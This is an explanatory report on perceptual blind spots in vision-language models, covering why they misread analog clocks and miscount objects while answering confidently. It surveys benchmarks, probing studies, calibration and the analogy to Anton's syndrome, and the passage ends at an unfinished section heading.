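# Perceptual blind spots in vision-language models and the confident answers that cover them

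## What is a perceptual blind spot, and when does an answer count as confabulated?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The chat assistants of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run on such models, and people use them to read photographs of receipts, charts, gauges and street signs. The models do most of this well, but they misread some things that people see without effort, such as the time on a clock or the number of mugs on a table. These failures are called perceptual blind spots. The wrong answer is often as fluent and specific as a correct one, and this is called confabulation.

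*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), a paper on training these models, reproduces a typical case. A model was given a picture of a clock with three hands. It placed the hour hand about halfway between 6 and 7, the minute hand about halfway between 8 and 9, and the red second hand about halfway between 10 and 11, then gave the time as 06:08:30. The paper labels this answer incorrect, and it also contradicts the model's own description, which would put the minutes at 42 or 43 and the seconds at 52 or 53. The model also describes both the hour hand and the minute hand as "black and longer". Someone who only wanted the time and couldn't see the clock would find nothing in the answer's tone to suggest a mistake.

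### From the picture to the words

A photograph passes through several stages before the first word of an answer appears, and detail can disappear at nearly all of them.

Many services shrink large images to a maximum size before passing them to the model. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 reduces a clock's minute hand from 8 pixels thick to 2, and the tick marks next to it may merge. The model normally receives no information about the original size.

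*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design from there on. The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's position, and updates each list using information from all the others. An encoder that divides a 384-pixel square into 14-pixel patches produces 27 patches per side, or 729 in all. A wall clock that fills a tenth of the picture's width then spans fewer than three patches, so the angle of its hour hand has to be captured in seven or eight lists of numbers.

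A connector, usually a single linear layer, converts these lists into visual tokens, which the language part can use. The language part takes these tokens together with the words of the question and generates the answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it. The image usually comes before the question, and each token can use only information from what precedes it, so the question cannot influence how the model encodes the image. Liu and colleagues found that placing text ahead of the image improved the model's internal representation of the image on the three tasks they tried.

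They also measured the loss of visual information inside models, mostly in LLaVA-OneVision 7B, a small open model, using six tasks such as outlining an object or matching points between two photographs. The model's encoder and connector together did worse on all six than the same encoder had done before it was trained as part of the model. The language part recovered some of the loss, but on three tasks its best internal representations still did worse than the original encoder. The information needed for outlining objects increased until about the fifteenth layer and then dropped steeply, probably because the later layers are mainly involved in producing text. In a third of the art-style questions of one benchmark, the relevant visual information was present inside the language part but never reached the output. Outsiders cannot examine the internals of the much larger closed models in this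 way, so it is unknown whether those models lose detail at the same points.

This design has no mechanism for flagging lost visual detail. The visual tokens may carry traces of blur, and models can describe a photograph as blurry, but a tick mark that vanished when the image was resized leaves nothing to describe. The last stage still produces a next word. An answer of "7:45" only has to be more probable than the alternatives, including "I can't tell."

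### What makes a weakness a blind spot

A perceptual blind spot is a kind of visual question that people answer easily but a given model answers unreliably. Identifying one requires evidence about both people and the model. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short-answer questions, follows the principle that benchmark makers should establish what people can solve independently of how models do. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave each of their original questions to four people without tools and kept it only if at least three got it right. People did best on the vision questions and worst on the mathematical and algorithmic ones. Models showed the reverse order, which is a good reason not to use a model's results to decide what counts as easy.

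Without the human check, an unclear image would look like a defect in the model. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes clocks that patients drew by hand for the Mini-Cog, a screening test for dementia. In one drawing, the two hands are nearly the same length. The reference reading is 12:20, but the model answered 4:00, which swaps the hour and minute hands. A person could easily make the same swap, and the sensible answer is that the drawing allows both readings.

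"Unreliably" is weaker than "always wrong". In November 2026 the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get four versions of a question right four times each. A blind spot can also be much narrower than a label like "spatial reasoning" suggests. In one group of four closely matched spatial questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same version, in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three versions drew 11 failures between them. (The exam's makers selected questions that some earlier model had failed, so it is better at finding weak points than at measuring how often ordinary users meet them.)

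### Confabulation and its neighbours

When the visual tokens do not settle an answer, the model often relies on its language prior, which is what it would expect the answer to be from the text alone. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, avoided clocks set to 10:10 when they collected photographs of instruments. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, still answered "10:10" on 73% of the real clocks, and GPT-5 did so on 20%. Lin and colleagues suspect the training data, since advertisers like to set watches to that time. If so, the habit comes partly from pictures, and "language prior" is a slightly narrow name for it.

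An answer about an image is confabulated when it is specific and fluent, shows no sign of doubt, and is not supported by the model's perception. An outsider sees only the answer, so this lack of support is hard to establish. The usual evidence is a wrong answer, but an answer can be wrong without being confabulated, or confabulated and still right. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the subdivisions on a measuring cylinder's scale, then made a second mistake that cancelled the first, so it gave the correct reading without the perception to support it. Better evidence comes from answers that stay the same when the input changes. According to *Time Blindness* (2025), models of the Qwen series kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever a test video contained.

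In a slip, by contrast, the working is sound and the error enters afterwards, as when someone reads a dial properly and writes down the wrong digit. Kelly and colleagues found slips in text tasks, where some responses derived the correct result step by step and then ended with a different one. It is not always clear whether an error is a slip. In a test reported in the blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 read 7:45 as 8:45 even though the two hands were coloured and the prompt named them. When asked in words, a model could explain correctly what an hour hand three-quarters of the way from 7 to 8 means. The post classes this as an error of convention rather than perception, which seems right, but the error recurs too regularly to be a chance slip.

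To lie, a speaker must believe one thing and want the listener to believe another. Nothing in the 06:08:30 answer requires us to assume either. Even the unused information that Liu and colleagues found would not make an answer a lie, because a middle layer can contain information that doesn't affect what the model writes.

"Hallucination" is the wider term for any content that the input or the facts do not support, including invented citations, whether or not the answer expresses doubt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) distinguish one more case, the mirage, in which a model describes an image that nobody supplied.

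### The patients behind the word

Neurologists use "confabulation" for false accounts that patients give in good faith, often to cover a gap in memory. The visual version is Anton's syndrome, in which patients blinded by brain damage deny that they are blind. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman blinded by strokes in both occipital lobes, the visual areas at the back of the brain. She walked into objects, denied any loss of sight and confabulated about her surroundings. The syndrome is named after Gabriel Anton, who described patients unaware of their own blindness and deafness. Joseph Babinski later called this unawareness of a deficit "anosognosia".

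No one knows why the patients deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours the explanation that damage to the connections between brain regions stops them from communicating. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* lists memory loss and confusion among the other proposed explanations.

The patients and the models are alike mostly in their output. This likeness gives no reason to think that a model has experiences, a damaged faculty of self-awareness, or a blindness that it is denying. The patients have lost their sight altogether, while a model that misreads a clock may read the maker's name on the dial perfectly. Doctors cannot yet explain the syndrome, so the disconnection theory cannot show that a model errs because its language part receives no information about what the encoder lost.

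The term "blind spot" comes from anatomy. The retina has no light-sensitive cells where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which creates a gap in vision about five degrees across. People hardly ever notice it because the other eye usually covers the gap, and when one eye is shut, the brain fills it with the surrounding colour and pattern. A model's blind spot also doesn't look like a gap, but it occurs with a particular kind of question rather than at a fixed place in the image.

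### Doubt, and what it is worth

Hedging means giving an answer with doubt or alternatives ("about 7:45, though it could be 8:45"). Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the evidence is insufficient. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives replies about a clock under several levels of pressure from the prompt. At a low level, the reply was that the time was "not clearly visible", which is an abstention. Under more pressure, the reply was roughly 10:10, with a remark that watch advertisements often show that time. At the highest level, the reply was 9:07, but it described the hour hand as just past 8 and the minute hand as on 7, which would make the time about 8:35.

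Confidence can also take the form of a number. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model gives, in words or figures, when someone asks. It is generated text like the rest of the answer, and can be just as detached from the image: in the same paper, one reply to a question about whether an object was in the picture gave "PRESENT/ABSENT" as its final answer and 100 as its confidence. Answer probability is the probability that the model's own output distribution assigns to the answer it produced. For an answer of several tokens it is the product of the probabilities at each step:

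P(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

where every factor also depends on the image and the question. A chat user never sees this figure. It also measures one wording, so that "7:45" and "a quarter to eight" compete with each other although they mean the same.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But a model that reads 60% of clocks correctly and reports 60% confidence in every reading is also perfectly calibrated, and its user still cannot tell which readings to trust.

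What a user needs is for doubt to go with error, and there are four cases.

| | No doubt shown | Doubt shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | The user can act on the answer at once | The user makes an unnecessary check |
| **Wrong** | The user acts on a false reading and has no reason to check | The user has a reason to check and can catch the error |

An abstention belongs in the right-hand column, in the upper or lower cell depending on whether the model's best guess would have been correct. An answer's column depends on whether the answer itself expresses doubt, because many users never read the reasoning that precedes it. Lin and colleagues give an example with an ammeter that showed 20 amperes. GPT-5's reasoning described the needle's position as "tricky to pinpoint" and included 27 and 28 as possible readings, but its answer was 26, with no sign of doubt. GPT-5-Mini's reasoning included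 18, 20 and 22, but its answer was 20, also with no sign of doubt. Both answers belong in the left-hand column, although GPT-5's was wrong and GPT-5-Mini's was a correct guess.

A wrong answer in the lower left cell is more harmful than the other kind, which only requires a second look. Someone enters the false reading in a log or bases a decision on it, and the photograph may be gone by the time the error causes trouble.

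Doubt on every answer would not help. Suppose a model reads 1,000 meters and gets 50 wrong. If it never expresses doubt, the user must check all 1,000 or accept 50 errors, and if it always expresses doubt the choice is exactly the same. If it expresses doubt on 40 of the wrong readings and 60 of the right ones, the user can check 100, catch 40 errors and let 10 through. In general,

P(wrong | doubt) = P(wrong) × P(doubt | wrong) / P(doubt),

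so when doubt is equally common in right and wrong answers, the last two terms cancel and it carries no information. This is why a count of hedges among a model's errors cannot settle whether its hedging is any use. Kelly and colleagues labelled hedging in wrong answers only, and they say themselves that they cannot tell whether it is more common when a model is wrong.

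## Can current models read an analog clock?

Current models read some analog clocks correctly and misread many others by hours. The positions of the hands determine the correct time, so researchers can often trace an error to one step of the reading. Sometimes the model could have caught the error by checking its own answer.

### From two angles to a time

A reader has to find the clock face, tell the hour hand from the minute hand, estimate the angle of each, and combine the angles into a time. The minute hand covers 360 degrees in 60 minutes, or 6 degrees a minute. The hour hand covers 30 degrees an hour and creeps forward half a degree every minute. Measured clockwise from 12, the positions at h hours and m minutes are therefore, in the notation of Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Get It Right*:

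minute hand = 6m degrees

hour hand = 30h + 0.5m degrees

Both formulas include the minutes, so a reader can check one hand against the other.

*It's About Time* (2021), a paper by Charig Yang, Weidi Xie and Andrew Zisserman, describes a specialised clock reader that answered 6:51 for a photograph of a clock showing 10:31, with hands of similar length. At 10:31 the minute hand stands at 6 × 31 = 186 degrees and the hour hand at 300 + 15.5 = 315.5 degrees. If the hands are swapped, 186 degrees gives an hour just past 6, and 315.5 degrees gives 315.5 / 6, or between 52 and 53 minutes. The swapped reading is about 6:52, very close to the program's answer.

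But at 6:52 the hour hand should be at 180 + 26 = 206 degrees, almost at the 7. In the photograph, the supposed hour hand is at 186 degrees, 20 degrees short. Yang, Xie and Zisserman explain that people resolve the ambiguity by noticing that this hand is too close to the 6.

The same check catches an answer that is off by a whole hour, such as reading 7:45 as 8:45, because the hour hand is then 30 degrees from where it should be. But the check requires accurate angle estimates. In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, Claude Opus 4.7 read 3:00 as 12:15 in all five trials when both hands were long. At 12:15 the hour hand should be at 7.5 degrees, but the hand the model took for it was at 0, and a reader whose estimates are off by 7 or 8 degrees can't detect that difference.

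### Scores since early 2025

*Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, February 2025) tested seven models on 62 clocks. Gemini 2.0 did best, reading 14 (22.6%) exactly right. GPT-4o read 5 correctly, and the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B read none. Even clocks set on the hour were hard, and all seven models misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00. Only one misread 12:00, where the hands overlap and confusing them doesn't change the reading. 12:00 may also be a familiar answer, and some models did tend towards a single default time. OpenAI's o1 read only 3 clocks correctly but answered 80% of date questions about yearly calendars correctly, so weak arithmetic probably doesn't explain its clock errors.

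Later that year Alek Safar built ClockBench, a set of 180 clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals, mirrored dials or colourful backgrounds. Each clock comes with four questions, 720 in all. A model has to read the time, add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, in September 2025 five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 11 models, read 13.3%. When a model did read a clock correctly, it almost always got the other three questions right.

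People and models differed even more in the size of their errors. The median error was three minutes for people, one hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest. An error on a 12-hour dial cannot exceed six hours, so random guessing would produce a median error of three hours. A three-minute error comes from slightly misjudging the minute hand, while an error of hours comes from badly misjudging the hour hand or confusing the two hands.

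Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.4 High had the top ClockBench score in March 2026, at 50.6%, according to the text and chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report's list of highlights gives 50.1%, but 50.6% must be correct, because it equals 91 clocks out of 180 and no whole number of clocks gives 50.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.9%.

The rise from 13.3% to 50.6% is not quite a like-for-like comparison. An undated leaderboard on the benchmark's own page, ClockBench's *Clock Bench*, gives the same models higher scores than the September article does, without explaining why. The number of clocks scored may have changed, since the September percentages match whole numbers of clocks out of 143 and the later ones match whole numbers out of 180.

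| Model | September 2025 | Later leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% (19 of 143) | 18.9% (34 of 180) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.5% (15 of 143) | 11.1% (20 of 180) |
| GPT-5 High | 8.4% (12 of 143) | 11.1% (20 of 180) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.6% (8 of 143) | 8.3% (15 of 180) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% (6 of 143) | 6.1% (11 of 180) |

The difference is 37, the same as the number of ClockBench clocks that show an impossible time. So the first scores apparently covered only valid clocks, while the later ones also give credit for recognising an impossible clock. The human score also rose, from 89.1% to 90.7%. If this explanation is right, GPT-5.4 High read between 54 and 91 of the 143 valid clocks, or 38% to 64%. Even 38% is almost three times the best score of September 2025.

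More reasoning does not reliably help. On the later leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High scored 11.1%. The "Instruct" version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, compared with 14.4% for the "Thinking" version.

### Newer models on photographs and generated clocks

Hayder Tirmazi's *time-wizard* (2026) tested three newer models at maximum reasoning effort on 200 photographs of real clocks, each cropped to the clock. GPT-5.6 Sol came within one minute of the correct time on 61.5% of them, Claude Fable 5.1 on 21.5% and Claude Opus 5 on 15.5%. Their mean errors were 65, 107 and 141 minutes, compared with 180 for random guessing. Tirmazi gives no human score and says that many such photographs are impossible for anyone to read to the minute, so the results are more useful for comparing the models with each other than with people.

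Another measurement comes from *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, in which Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks at a requested time. They checked the drawings with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the specialised reader from *It's About Time*. A drawing passed if the checking model's answer put both hands within 6 degrees of the requested position, which is one minute for the minute hand.

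| Reader | Quarter-hour times | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised reader | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

These figures show how often each reader's answer matched the requested time. Güzelant and colleagues do not report how often the readers agreed with one another on individual clocks. Still, the specialised reader's answers matched the requested times equally often on both sets, so the drop for the two general models probably comes from their reading rather than from the drawings. None of the "other times" had a minute value divisible by five, so a reader that rounds to the nearest five minutes would pass every quarter hour and fail about half of the rest. Rounding could explain much of the drop, and familiarity with times like 3:15 could explain some of it too.

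The specialised reader's answers can't be treated as ground truth, since it read only 18.5% of times correctly on the real photographs of Choi and colleagues. But on the generated clocks it was close to the three human annotators, whose readings matched the requested time in 75.3% of cases on a smaller sample.

Opus 5 did far better here than on Tirmazi's photographs, even though its output was limited to 1,024 tokens instead of 32,000. Clean, centred drawings seem to be much easier for it to read than a station clock photographed from the platform.

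### Which step fails

Small angular errors alone cannot explain answers that are off by hours. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a self-published set of tests, isolates the steps of reading a clock by changing one feature at a time. In one test, Opus 4.7 had to name the letter indicated by a single pointer on a half-circle scale. It was right in all 185 trials when the pointer's tip reached the letters. With a pointer half as long, it was right 53% of the time, and its worst answers were at the opposite end of the scale. An hour hand usually stops short of the numerals, which may be why models have more trouble reading it than the minute hand.

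Colour helped the models tell the hands apart. When both hands were long, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got 29 of 50 readings right. With a red hour hand and a blue minute hand, and a prompt that identified which was which, they got 38 and 43 right, and nearly all the swaps between the hands disappeared.

Errors can also combine. One of Tirmazi's photographs shows a sharp station clock at 1:20, which GPT-5.6 Sol read as 10:07. Tirmazi attributes this to swapped hands, but a swap alone would give about 4:07. The answer would fit if the model also read the wrong end of the minute hand, since the 10 is directly opposite the 4. Opus 5 answered 10:22, which a swap does not explain, because the minutes are nearly right and the hour is far from either hand.

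Swapping the hands accounts for more errors in some models than in others. Choi and colleagues scored readings of their 5,247 test photographs twice, the second time counting a reading with swapped hands as correct. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, this raised accuracy only from 6.0% to 7.3%, so most of its failures had some other cause.

### A skill or a pattern

Training on more clocks improves scores, but a model could improve either by learning the rule or by memorising what particular clocks look like. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (May 2025), Fu, González and colleagues tried to separate the two. GPT-4.1 could already read their plain synthetic clocks fairly well. They made a second set with dials distorted like Salvador Dalí's melting watches, and a third with thinner hands that ended in arrowheads. They then trained the model further,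 or fine-tuned it, on 300 additional clocks from each set and measured the mean error over 150 random times.

| Clocks | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 232 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Distorted dial | 1,381 seconds | 784 seconds |
| Changed hands | 3,727 seconds | 2,894 seconds |

Someone who knows the rule for reading a clock applies the same two formulas whatever the hands look like. When only the appearance of the hands changed, GPT-4.1 misread the time by about an hour on average, and further training reduced that error by less than a quarter. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised patterns from its training images.

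Much of the error came from confusing the hands. On 45 of the clocks with changed hands, the model mixed up the hands, and its mean error was 2.8 hours. On another 99 it told them apart, and the error was under 15 minutes, though still nearly four times that on plain clocks. The changed shape alone added little error. When the picture contained only an hour hand, the model misjudged its direction by 6.5 degrees with the normal hand and 8.1 degrees with the changed one. Fu and colleagues infer that confusion about one feature worsens the model's reading of others.

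Their figures contain another hint that GPT-4.1 relies on memorised patterns. It did better with a whole clock than with a lone hand, and its hour hand was off by only 2.4 degrees on complete plain clocks. A model that works out the time from each hand's angle should not do worse with one hand than with three. The comparison is loose, because the lone-hand test required a tick mark instead of a time.

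This conclusion calls for caution because the extra training included altered clocks, so the modest gains on them show slow learning more than a failure to transfer to something new. Fu and colleagues also assumed, without testing anyone, that people would read the altered clocks easily. However, Stanford HAI describes a later version of the study with 5,000 synthetic training images, in which the models improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with altered features.

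Real photographs make better training material than synthetic clocks. Choi and colleagues raised the open model Llama-3.2-11B's score from 1.4% to 45.8% with about 7,000 photographs, while 100,000 synthetic clocks raised it only to 22% or 23%. Tirmazi trained a very small model, with 450 million parameters, on 2,796 photographs in 142 seconds. It came within a minute on 59% of the test clocks, which is within sampling error of GPT-5.6 Sol's result. So this kind of system can learn to read clocks. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, and Tirmazi did not try drawings or altered clocks, so the result doesn't show whether the small model learned the rule.

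### Doubt in the wrong answers

None of these studies recorded whether the wrong answers expressed doubt, and several used methods that would have excluded almost any expression of it. Saxena and colleagues used a program that extracted only the time from each reply, so any hedge would have been lost before scoring. Güzelant and colleagues told the models to reply with "ONLY the time" but let their human annotators mark a clock as unreadable. The annotators gave a time for about 98% of the clocks from the new generator, but for only 33% to 80% of the clocks from each older generator.

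Tirmazi counted the replies that contained no valid time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had none in 200 clocks, and Fable 5.1 had two, both because it ran out of tokens before answering. One photograph, labeled 1:00, was so blurred that every model got it wrong. The three large models answered 6:00, 7:55 and 7:10. However, the question asked for an hour and a minute in a fixed format, so these answers do not show whether the models would have said the clock was too blurred if they had been free to do so.

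ClockBench came closest to letting a model say it couldn't read a clock, since the model could declare the clock invalid. Grok 4 did so for 114 clocks (63.3%), and at least 77 of those rejections were wrong. It also read the smallest share of valid clocks correctly of any model, at 0.7%. Calling a clock invalid attributes the problem to the clock rather than to the model's sight. A model that finds that the two hands contradict each other must still work out whether the clock is impossible or the reading is wrong, and ClockBench's questions were only about the clock.

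## Why do models miscount objects they can recognise?

Models that correctly name the mugs on a table often miscount them. Counting seems easier than reading a clock, which requires measuring angles and combining them, because the model only has to find each mug once and give the total.

People can tell exactly how many objects they see at a glance when there are up to about four, an ability psychologists call subitizing. With more objects, they have to count serially, keeping track of which ones they have counted, or estimate. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) takes the requirements of serial counting from research on children. Each object gets exactly one number word, the words come in a fixed order, and the last word gives the size of the group. The objects can be of any kind and can be counted in any order. Children learn this slowly, and even those who know the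 routine lose their place in large or untidy groups.

### How accuracy falls with number

Jia and colleagues showed nine models pictures of black dots and two sets of photographs, and asked for the count as a single number. They summarised each model's results on the dots by its exact range, the largest number of dots before its smoothed accuracy curve drops below 80%.

| Model | Exact range (dots) | Photos of 2–10 objects | Photos of 8–80 objects |
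|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 65.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62.2% | 11.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 58.9% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74.4% | 22.0% |

All nine models did well with up to four dots, and beyond their ranges they mostly counted too few. Some of the ranges are rough estimates. For example, Grok 4.20's has a 95% interval from 3 to 20.

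The two strongest Gemini models can count 150 dots, but even the best models got only about 20% of the photographs with 61 to 80 objects right. Objects in photographs overlap, vary in size and run off the edge, so models probably struggle to find them as much as to add them up. Some models do count well in some kinds of picture. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a test on scientific figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 89.2% of the counting questions correctly, compared with 81.0% overall. GPT-5.2 scored 76.1% on counting, and the small model Phi-4 scored only 13.0%.

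The background and the wording of the question also affect how accurately models count. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) tested open models on synthetic images with up to 50 objects. With fewer than ten objects, most models were off by less than 10% on average, but the error grew quickly beyond 30 objects. On textured backgrounds, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was off by 64% when asked only for the number of "distinct objects". Adding the objects' colour to the question cut the error to about 21%, perhaps because the model had been counting parts of the background pattern.

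The effect of crowding is less clear. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered directly, it counted clustered dots correctly more often than dots in a nearly regular grid (66.7% against 51.4%), so closeness alone doesn't explain its errors.

Models score lower on images that mix several kinds of object. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) built VLMCountBench from plain triangles, squares and circles, with 1 to 20 of each kind and no overlaps. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. For images with several kinds of shape, the score is the share of kinds that the model counted exactly.

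| Model | One kind | Two kinds | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 21% | 22% |

When images contained only one kind of shape, the best score was 60%, although Qwen's wrong answers were usually close. Guo and colleagues are therefore generous in concluding that models count reliably in this case. They attribute the lower scores on mixed images to the mixture of shapes, but an image with three kinds also contains about three times as many shapes, so the effect of mixture cannot be separated from the effect of number. Telling the models to count one half of the image and then the other, or one kind of shape at a time, did not generally improve their scores.

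A model can also count the wrong things accurately. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,586 photographs with decoys that can lead a model to count the wrong way. Frontier models scored below 50%, but a cue about how to count raised their scores by 12 to 22 points. So the models could often carry out the right procedure but didn't choose it without the cue. More capable models and those with larger thinking budgets often benefited more from the cue, which suggests that extra reasoning does little to help a model notice what it is meant to count.

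### The dog with five legs

A correct answer about the number of legs on a dog in an ordinary photograph is poor evidence that a model counted them, because it can recall that dogs have four. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that recall and counting would lead to different answers. They gave 91 animals an extra leg, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and made similar changes to the stripes and stars of logos and flags. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog has given the usual number instead of the number shown.

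Vo and colleagues tested five models in May 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. Their accuracy averaged only 2.12% when counting the legs of altered animals, and nearly all of that came from GPT-4.1, which scored 9.5%. They averaged 6.1% on altered logos and 9.3% on altered flags. Over the whole test, which also included game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids, 75.7% of answers matched the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted.

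Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, hardly helped. But some of the alterations were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a cleaner test on newer models. They made 554 pairs of images that differ in the count of one part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels, and kept most of the counts small. Twenty-five people saw each image for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. A majority vote hides individual slips, so one person would probably score somewhat lower. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B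 (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), scored highest on the altered images.

So the 2.12% no longer describes current models, although the rise is not an exact measure of progress because the two studies used different images. Alzahrani and colleagues offered four possible answers, which allows lucky guesses, but the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves. The researchers also switched off reasoning for the main test. Four open models gained only 3.8 points on average with reasoning on, but the researchers did not repeat this comparison for Sonnet 5.

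In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number. If they were just bad at counting, their errors should be spread over more numbers. They gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the images with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Counting ability still played some role, because accuracy fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

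Seeing the animal seems to be enough to trigger the usual answer, because replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had been altered. Alzahrani and colleagues examined the internals of two models and found that both gave less weight to the visual tokens covering those parts on the images they got wrong. Artificially increasing that weight raised accuracy by 3.3 points across the open models. All these gains are small, so none of these explanations accounts for most of the problem.

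Targeted training helps more, but its gains are limited. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen models initially scored 0% on Vo and colleagues' altered animals. Training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs raised their scores to between 22% and 35%. It helped less, and less consistently, with other altered objects.

Both altered-image studies called for a bare number or a choice from a list, so a model that detected the fifth leg and identified it as unusual had no room in its answer to report this.

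### Three places where a count can fail

A game board has no usual number of stones, so recall cannot explain why a model miscounts them. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides counting into three stages: telling the objects apart, representing how many there are, and putting that number into words.

To control what a model had learned, they trained a tiny one from scratch. It learned to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones on pictures of Go boards only up to 49. White stones in varying numbers kept it from judging by how full the board looked. The trained model counted perfectly up to 49 stones and got none right from 50 onwards, although it could use every number word up to 99. (Its text counting broke down at 100 in the same way, so it had not learned a general rule there either.)

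The first test checked whether the model could still distinguish the stones. Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to decide whether a single visual token contained a black stone. The board has 361 points, with one token for each, and the sum of the probe's decisions is what they call the hidden number:

N_H = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

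Here zᵢ is the token for one point, and f is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 otherwise. The difference between N_H and the true number measures the error in seeing, and the difference between N_H and the model's answer measures the error that enters later. The error in seeing stayed at zero up to 120 stones, even though the probe had trained only on boards with 49 or fewer. The later error jumped at 50 stones. On boards within the training range, hiding one to five stone tokens lowered the model's answer by exactly the number hidden, so the model uses these tokens to count.

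In the second stage, the model was shown a board next to a list of characters and had to judge whether there were as many stones as characters. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy declined within that range and fell to chance above 99 stones.

That left the last stage, where the model puts the number into words. Its wrong answers clustered at 49, the largest number it had learned for images, and at 5 and 6, rather than scattering around the true number as estimation errors would. In other cases it gave no answer. Pang and colleagues also looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that each kind of counting depended on. In about 74% of cases, counting stones and counting characters had no heads in common. They conclude that the failure lies in this last stage because the model represents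 number separately for images and text, and only training connects the two.

They then repeated the probing on Qwen3-VL-32B, an ordinary open model, with smaller boards and up to 20 stones. The accuracy of its answers fell steeply beyond five stones and was close to zero by 15. However, the count probed from its internal activations was off by less than 0.1 on average, and this information remained almost intact through the first 40 layers of the language part.

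This is good evidence that Qwen represents each stone, but weaker evidence that it represents the total, because the probe is applied to one token at a time and the researchers add up the results. A model could encode every stone correctly without ever summing them. The comparison test is more relevant to whether a model computes a total, but the researchers ran it only on the tiny model. The boards were also unusually easy to see, since each stone filled exactly one visual token, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs may add recognition errors.

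### Do models count at all?

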